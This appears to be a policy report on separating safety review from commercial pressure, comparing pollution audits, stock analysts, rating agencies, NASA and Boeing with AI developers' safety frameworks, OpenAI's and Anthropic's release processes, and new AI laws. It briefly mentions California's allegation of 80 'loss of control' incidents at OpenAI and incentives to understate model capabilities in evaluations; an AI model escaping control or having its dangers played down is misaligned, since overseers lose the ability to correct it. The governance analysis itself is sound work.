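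Gujarat changed its rules in response. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the study, the regulator's leaders approved a revised scheme in 2012 and issued it in January 2015. It requires auditors to be assigned at random (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). In 2025 India adopted national audit rules that also include random selection and exclude auditors with ties to the project (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) noted that these rules do not address conflicts arising from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later guidelines. If plants negotiate the fee, the national system will lack one of the parts that Duflo and colleagues considered necessary.

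The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though the benefit figure is a tentative estimate that relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

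Investment banks have a similar conflict inside a single company. Their analysts advise investors on which shares to buy, while their bankers earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, some analysts published favourable research to help the bankers win business. In 2003 a federal court approved a $1.4 billion settlement with ten large firms and two individuals, according to *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*, a notice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Two more firms joined in 2004.

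The settlement imposed something close to a full firewall. Bankers could have no say in the research budget or in which companies the analysts covered. The two groups had to work in separate places, and a committee had to protect the integrity of the research. The lawyer Cydney Posner listed these terms among those that remained after a court loosened the settlement in 2010. Firms also had to chaperone all communication between analysts and bankers.

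*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less frequent and more informative, roughly meaning that share prices responded more strongly to them. Neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more frequent but less informative. Many firms had replaced five grades with three, so a "hold" could now cover anything from mild approval to serious doubt. Overall, recommendations became less informative.

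Comparing analysts within the industry gives better evidence about the firewall itself. After the reforms, analysts covering their own bank's clients were no more likely than other analysts to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. The separation therefore seems to have corrected only the bias towards praise. Similarly, reviewers behind a firewall at an AI developer might stop endorsing weak safeguards but still avoid recommending a delay.

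The effects of the reforms are hard to separate from those of other events. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) explained that the industry's self-regulators introduced new rules for all brokerages at about the same time as the settlement, which covered only the biggest. The stock market had also crashed, which would have made many analysts gloomier anyway. In 2012 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed existing studies and concluded that the settlement and the other rules were generally associated with better recommendations. A study twenty years after the settlement found that the improvement had helped institutional investors but not private ones, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*.

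Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, questioned how much harm the bias had done. They agreed that conflicts made analysts more optimistic, especially during the boom. But share prices and trading reacted as if investors discounted the advice of conflicted analysts, and the recommendations' performance over the following year was unrelated to the size of the conflict. Professional investors could discount the advice because they knew which banks served which companies. People outside an AI developer can't do the same with a safety finding if they don't know that it exists or who influenced it.

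The terms of the settlement no longer apply. The firms still bound by it asked a court in 2025 to end the remaining restrictions, and the commission agreed on 5 December, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, confirmed in *Time to Move On* that the court then approved the change. FINRA's Rule 2241 now imposes most of the same restrictions on the original firms and more than 250 others. Bankers still may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, but a chaperone no longer has to be present whenever they talk to analysts.

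Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the commission, warned that analysts might become corrupt again. He cited a brokerage outside the settlement whose analyst had improperly solicited business from a company planning to sell shares in 2014. Cook answered that analysts at several firms inside the settlement had done the same over that share sale, so the stricter rules had not prevented it. The chaperones were therefore fallible, but they may still have discouraged other conversations, which nobody can count.

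Separation may also have reduced research on smaller companies. Mark Uyeda, a member of the commission, argued that the settlement had this effect, according to Free Writings' *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement* (2025). Cook cited a 2022 commission staff study that confirmed the decline in coverage, but he attributed it to a variety of factors. If banking fees once paid for much of the research, a firewall that cut the connection would probably leave less money for it. A safety team that gained independence could likewise lose its share of the product budget.

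The remaining rules may also weaken. In October 2026 FINRA listed among its priorities a plan to "streamline" its research rules as far as the law allows. *Form Meets Function*, by the industry's trade association, SIFMA, calls for FINRA to drop the duty to disclose when an analyst's pay depends on banking revenue, because other rules already forbid such pay. The argument is reasonable on its own terms. But the settlement's restrictions lapsed for much the same reason, and a firewall can lose several layers if each one looks redundant while the others are in place.

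### A rating agency on the stock market

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, tested an allegation made in Congress that Moody's loosened its standards to win business after its shares began trading in 2000. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Moody's ratings after the listing with the change in the ratings of its rival S&P.

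Moody's ratings became significantly more favourable to borrowers than S&P's, both for corporate bonds and for structured finance products, which bundle many loans together. The change was larger for clients with whom Moody's had a greater conflict of interest. Kedia and colleagues also tested whether Moody's had good reason to become more generous, but found little evidence that its higher ratings predicted defaults better.

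The study is weaker evidence about share listings in general than its title suggests, because both agencies already belonged to listed companies before 2000, Moody's to Dun & Bradstreet and S&P to McGraw-Hill. The listing gave Moody's its own share price, which depended almost entirely on its ratings revenue and which its managers could watch every day. This change is still relevant to AI developers that plan to list their shares, since a listing would make each product launch more visible in the price. But only Moody's went through it, and anything else that happened at either agency around 2000 could have affected the comparison.

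A second study by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou links ratings more directly to owners. It found that Moody's gave relatively favourable ratings to companies in which its own large shareholders had invested, and that the advantage grew with the size and duration of those investments. The shareholders need not have asked for this, because analysts can look up who owns Moody's and what else those owners hold.

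Both studies compare Moody's with S&P, although S&P had the same kind of paying clients. Both agencies later settled with the American government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). If S&P's standards were also slipping, the comparison would understate how far Moody's standards had slipped.

In two other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite, researchers looked for better standards of comparison. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency, a ratings team with close ties to the business and a surveillance team that monitored products after their sale. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that borrowers pay with one that investors pay. The agencies' ratings differed more when the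 borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang's study is perhaps the closest parallel in the financial research to an AI developer's safety function, because both teams worked for the same company and judged the same products. Their result also suggests an easily tracked warning sign, a growing gap between what a product team and a separate team conclude from similar evidence.

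### The loss of the shuttle Columbia

NASA has no shareholders, but budgets and launch dates can affect its programme managers' safety judgements in the same way that revenue affects a company's. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

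The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, considered NASA's culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They were also trying to complete a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some had received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

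NASA had safety staff who might have resisted this pressure, but they lacked independence. The safety office at headquarters set policy but had no direct control over work on the shuttle. The staff who did the safety work relied largely on funding from the programmes they were checking. In meetings they could either endorse the engineers' analysis or argue against colleagues who nearly always had more information. This is the weakness one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority.

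The board called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control over all shuttle safety staff.

NASA had received similar advice before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency. NASA created one, but 17 years later the Columbia board found that the office did not have the independence or power the commission had intended.

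The second reform has lasted longer, though NASA changed it early on. NASA first gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. Michael Griffin, who took over the agency in 2005, moved the authority into the engineering departments of the space centres. NASA's rules still provide for separate engineering and safety authorities, funded from outside the programmes, and for appeals up to the agency's head.

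Before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded that they opposed the launch because foam might come off again. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal further, because the astronauts could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight succeeded. Griffin's reasons may have been sound, but one successful flight doesn't prove it. The new arrangement ensured that the objections reached the person in charge in writing before the launch, which had not happened with Columbia, but it did not give the objectors a veto.

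In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts after some of its thrusters had failed. Boeing believed the capsule could carry them safely. Bill Nelson, then NASA's head, said the lessons of Challenger and Columbia had influenced the decision. The decision is encouraging, but NASA was overruling a contractor, which is easier than overruling one of its own programmes.

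### Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator

At Boeing, some employees who made safety judgements had more formal power than NASA's safety staff because they acted for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing still pays and manages its authorised engineers.

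Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of data from a single faulty sensor. An inquiry by the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, described pressure from both customers and managers. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, giving it a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Of the engineers acting for the FAA who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

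They had the right to decide but no separate reporting line, while NASA's safety staff could give advice but had neither a veto nor secure funding. Both arrangements failed, which fits the idea that the parts of a firewall depend on one another, although two cases can't prove it.

In December 2020, Congress banned interference with the engineers who act for the FAA, gave the agency a say in their appointment and ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees had different beliefs about safety at the company. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of these engineers, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it concluded that managers could still retaliate through an engineer's salary or layoff ranking.

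The panel was right to worry. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these engineers to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the engineer had found that it did not meet the standards. Congress had made such interference illegal nearly three years earlier. The proposed fines were tiny for a company with more than $60 billion in annual revenue.

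During the same period, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. A firewall might not have prevented this, because the failure was in manufacturing rather than in an engineer's judgement under pressure. The FAA limited production of the aircraft afterwards. In September 2025 it restored some of the power to certify planes as safe to fly that it had taken from Boeing after the crashes, and let Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issue certificates in alternate weeks. This is a useful model of partial trust for AI developers, because inspectors who do the same work every other week can notice if the company's standards slip.

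### What experiments, rule changes and inquiries can establish

Accident investigators study one disaster closely and rarely study the organisations that avoided one. If 80% of organisations had safety staff who depended on the programmes they checked, and this had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find dependent staff after 80% of accidents. NASA's safety staff lacked independence throughout much of the shuttle programme, including the 87 successful flights between Challenger and Columbia. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that looked like one of hundreds at the time can seem unmistakable afterwards.

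The inquiries into Columbia and the 737 MAX could draw on internal emails, minutes and interviews to show who knew about a danger, what they asked for and who refused. A statistical study would not have found the NASA screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline, or the discount Boeing promised Southwest if MAX pilots needed simulator training. This kind of evidence can establish that commercial or schedule pressure reached a particular decision, and how. It is much weaker at showing whether a different reporting line would have prevented the accidents, since a more independent reviewer might also have misjudged the danger from the foam that struck Columbia.

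Studies of rule changes and listings cover thousands of ordinary decisions, including the uneventful ones that inquiries miss. The analyst research has an advantage over the Moody's study because it covers many firms that changed and can compare analysts with and without a conflict in the same market. But regulators wrote the rules in response to a scandal, when firms had other reasons to behave better. Neither design can rule out that publicity, lawsuits or a falling market caused some of the change.

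Only the Gujarat result can be attributed to the new rules with much confidence, and that experiment took place under favourable conditions. The law set a limit for each pollutant, someone else could repeat the measurement within days, and a regulator could close the plant. AI developers have no agreed limits for most dangers. Their reviewers have to measure honestly, as pollution auditors do, but they also have to decide what to measure and anticipate dangers nobody has seen before.

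A large AI developer could still run part of the experiment on itself. For each new model, it could randomly assign dangerous-capability tests to testers who report to the product side and testers who don't, then have a third group repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. The company would have direct evidence for separation if the testers who report to the product side missed or played down more dangers, and evidence for integration if they found more because they knew the model better. Either result would apply only to dangers that a repeated test can reveal.

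## Who can stop a release inside an AI developer

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior management decides whether to release a model, though at each company a body above management can intervene in some cases. Their rules are in the frontier safety frameworks that developers began to publish in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of these documents for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. The entries in the table below for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI follow the 2025 versions covered by that study. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic also reflect documents from 2026.

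| Developer | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who appoints and removes the advisers | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company staff, some outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Management; the board can reverse its decision | Management appointed them as of 2024; no removal protection | Main findings behind major releases |
| Anthropic | Company staff, some outside input | Internal and outside reviewers, no standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve some risk reports | Not stated for staff; the trust approves the choice of outside reviewers | Risk reports every three to six months, list of safety goals |
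| Google DeepMind | Company staff | Outside experts, if the company wishes | A governance body that the framework does not identify | Not stated | No commitment to publish test results |
| Meta | Company staff, outside experts "where relevant" | Staff from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not stated | No detailed commitment |
| Microsoft | Company staff | Not stated | Designated senior executives | Not stated | The model's capabilities and limitations |
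| xAI | Company staff, possibly outside reviewers | Not stated | Not clearly stated | Not stated | Test results |

None of the six frameworks protects advisers from removal. A company could protect them in unpublished contracts, but then nobody outside the company would know if it later withdrew the protection.

Microsoft is the clearest of the six about who is responsible for each risk, because it delegates that authority to named senior posts. This makes it easier to hold someone accountable after a mistake. But an executive who is also responsible for a product's revenue belongs to the commercial side, so a developer can assign responsibility clearly and still have no firewall.

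### OpenAI's path to a release decision

OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, together with a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The SAG's members come from different parts of the company (OpenAI, 2025) and, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), are company leaders. The SAG therefore resembles a committee of executives more than the independent agency that Caputo had in mind.

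Before anyone tests a model, OpenAI staff write threat models, which are accounts of how a model could contribute to severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves them. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each area.

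Suppose the safety lead whose team found a model giving usable help with a biological weapon works at OpenAI. Her team has to judge whether the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If it does, the model has reached the High threshold, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it has reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

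The safety lead's few dozen test questions would probably not settle the matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, distinguishes quick tests, which measure proxies, from fuller investigation. A high score on the quick tests means only that the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. OpenAI says it did this out of caution, so she could cite the precedent but could not insist that the company follow it.

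Staff next compile two documents for the SAG: a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. The SAG assesses the danger that would remain with the safeguards in place and makes a recommendation to management, which can approve or reject it. Management can also decide without the SAG, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

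The SAG has regular access to information but no power to decide. If management rejects its advice, the written recommendation should remain on file, but a case that never reaches the group will leave much less of a record.

This possibility became more important in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews during research, before employees use a model and before customers do. Covering the earlier stages is an improvement, since a model can do damage inside the company and employees may use it for months before its release. But the post states only that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee. Some discretion is reasonable, because a committee of busy executives can't examine every experimental model, but it lets whoever sorts the cases keep a difficult one away from the SAG.

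The testers have also changed. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated summary of press coverage. If the new testers work more closely with the engineers, they may find dangers earlier. But they may also have other work that is easier to measure and reward, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

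OpenAI is considering adding a safety check during training. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still drafting the rules. A safety case would shift the burden of proof to the team, which would have to show that it could safely continue. Today reviewers usually have to show why it should stop. This matches Aghion and Tirole's exception, in which a poorly informed superior keeps real authority by refusing every proposal until she sees proof.

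On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at this threshold, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the company controls when development can resume.

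### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic concentrates responsibility in one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and had to ensure that safety work received sufficient resources. The officer and the chief executive received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3 keeps the post, and the officer oversees compliance with the policy.

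An officer with the right to approve releases can do more than an adviser whom management may ignore. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the officer was supposed to take risk decisions or to challenge the people who take them. An officer who does both has to check their own work. When Anthropic filled the post in October 2024, it chose Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues would find it hard to overrule or mislead a founder with deep technical knowledge. But however conscientious he is, he has a large personal interest in the company's success, so the post does not meet the definition of a firewall.

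Staff who think that Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously. Under version 2.2, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer went to the board. In March, Anthropic (2026) announced in its record of changes to the policy that it had added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route could matter most in practice, because it lets an engineer who sees a skipped test ask, without accusing anyone, whether the policy required it.

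The reporting channel covers violations of the policy, but many concerns about a release don't involve a violation. If management hears a reviewer's objection, follows every step the policy requires and releases the model anyway, the reviewer has no violation to report. When a developer loosens the policy, it therefore also narrows what reviewers can report.

Anthropic also has an outside organisation check each year whether it followed its main procedures. Version 2.2 limited this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people received a report on time without judging whether its conclusions were sensible. Checking procedure is still useful. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others, an omission that could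 have made the models look less capable than they were.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the RSP, in September 2023, consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, and if it could not do so in time, it would pause. Such a rule can provide some of the protection of a firewall. Once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the safety staff no longer have to persuade management that the danger justifies a delay, because the company has already decided that it does.

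The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed one in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

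Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. It lists the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do and, separately, a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. The first set includes Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The new version moved protection against model theft by the most capable governments to the second set.

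Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest level of security for a model was "currently not possible".

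Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would take the lead. Outsiders can't easily test this argument, and it is convenient for a company with a product to sell, but it could still be right. A pause by one developer reduces the total danger only if its models would have added more danger than its safety research and example would have removed. However, competitors can make the same argument about Anthropic, and no developer will pause if they all accept it.

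According to Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for the Centre for the Governance of AI, one justification for it was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. That incentive could lead managers to contest a finding or a sympathetic tester to choose an easier test. The new policy makes honest reporting easier, but it does so by reducing what a report can force the company to do.

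In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger and explains why the company is proceeding. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy. The board and the trust must approve the report if a decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the danger competitors already create. This safeguard is well placed because competitive pressure is the most obvious commercial reason to proceed. But management writes the report, so it has considerable influence over which arguments appear in it.

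Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit openly what it would do than to make a promise it was unlikely to keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they objected that the company would mostly be judging its own work. Anthropic had to get outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had removed a significant amount from the report's public version.

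Anthropic has since answered part of that criticism. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed the trust to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This gave the trust real power, because management can no longer avoid scrutiny simply by finding that a report does not qualify. Version 3.1, earlier the same month, had clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. But that decision belongs to management, so a safety reviewer cannot use the provision to force a pause that management opposes.

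### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much these frameworks commit their publishers to. They took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each one. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's response. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

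Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and the lowest score was Cohere's 8. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median was only 20. This suggests that many developers could improve their internal rules considerably by borrowing from their competitors.

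Independent oversight was particularly weak. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and only Anthropic scored above 25 per cent. Seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside assessors write their reports without interference. Only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had a well-defined management committee for risk, and SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

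A developer's average score can hide a missing part of its firewall. Good threat models raise the average, but they don't compensate for a reviewer whom management can ignore. OpenAI scored 35 per cent on governance. If it had scored 12 per cent, as Google DeepMind did, its total would have fallen only to 27.5 per cent and it would still have come second.

A single score can also make a committee look much stronger than it is. OpenAI received 90 per cent for its advisory committee, the SAG, because its framework describes the committee's duties in detail. It received 50 per cent on the separate criterion of challenging management, because management can decide without the SAG.

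The study also scores companies on their promises, which they can break or exceed. xAI promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company with excellent private safeguards but a vague framework would score badly. Rankings also change when researchers count other evidence. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, with 21 per cent against 20, but the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at wider safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its scores reflect neither the removal of the promise to pause nor the trust's new powers.

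### The case for internal audit

Most of the governance missing at AI developers would be routine at a bank. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, describes a company's defences as three lines. At an AI developer, the first line would be the research and product teams that create and manage the risk, and the second would be the safety staff who advise and challenge them. The third, internal audit, checks whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, not to the managers it examines.

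Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should set up internal audit teams. The auditors would examine whether a company's methods for deciding if a model is safe to release were adequate and whether staff followed them, but would not make that decision themselves. They would also report the company's risks to the board independently of management, and could receive reports from worried employees.

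At OpenAI, for instance, an auditor could sample the determinations that never went to the SAG and check whether they should have. She could compare a team's original test results with the report that reached management and look for warnings missing from the report. To do this, she would need the right to see test records, drafts, messages and models without needing permission from the people responsible for them. She could also arrange unannounced repeat tests like those in Gujarat.

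Caputo found that OpenAI's board lacked an independent source of information, which internal audit would provide. A protected reviewer might block too many releases, but internal auditors could not block any because they would have no veto.

Schuett acknowledged that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last problem is probably the most serious at an AI developer, because few people understand dangerous-capability tests and most of them already work for the teams they would have to check. A company that hired generalists instead could end up with auditors who check only that the paperwork is complete.

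The auditors' salaries would be a minor expense for the largest developers. A team of 20 at $500,000 a person would cost $10 million a year. The larger burden could be the time researchers spend answering the auditors' questions, often in the weeks before a launch. Auditors could reduce this by examining most decisions after the launch, but the board would then learn of a mistake only once the model was in use.

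Microsoft came closest to having such a function, scoring 50 per cent in the SaferAI study, because the company's general internal audit covers its framework. It is unclear whether the auditors examine the dangers of AI models or only check compliance with procedure.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and what internal governance practices ensure that staff follow these procedures. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework.

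The law lets each company choose its governance practices and does not require an advisory committee, a separate reporting line or removal protection. A company can breach only what it has promised, so it has a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and phrases such as "may consider" make violations harder to prove. The maximum fine is less than a third of the $3.1 million that American regulators proposed fining Boeing in 2025.

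OpenAI has responded by keeping two frameworks. It uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law and the European rules, while its Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its RSP. A developer that broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy would probably not violate SB 53's duty to follow the published legal framework.

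OpenAI's legal document is in some ways stronger than its Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the framework's thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. But it adds little about who decides on a release. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, with recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

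European rules cover a company's internal organisation in more detail. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. The last is essentially a role for internal audit or an equivalent. The code also calls for enough resources and a healthy risk culture. One suggested sign of such a culture is that staff who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias.

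This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a firewall, though much depends on what regulators accept as "sufficient" or "appropriate". In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $600 million, enough to matter in a launch decision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show that it meets the same legal duties by other means.

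New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Its final version closely follows California's law, so a company that complies with one should need few organisational changes to comply with the other.

### The voluntary White House accord

In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Its terms go further than California's SB 53, which requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but does not make them hire any. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

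The accord has already had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. The assessors can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to the engineers responsible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The written rules on publication are an improvement, because none of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. The assessors can report what they find, but OpenAI selects them, and its management still decides whether to release a model.

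In the same week, California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages about how it made decisions, which nobody can do under the accord.

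## Boards and trusts with power over the chief executive

Executives who can overrule safety advice may be more careful if somebody can dismiss them for it. At most companies, the power to dismiss a chief executive belongs to a board chosen by shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic gave much of that power to people investors had not chosen. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and most of the directors lost their seats within five days.

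### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control. They chose their own successors and apparently had no duty to make money for investors, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft eventually owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary, but the directors could still dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft or anyone else.

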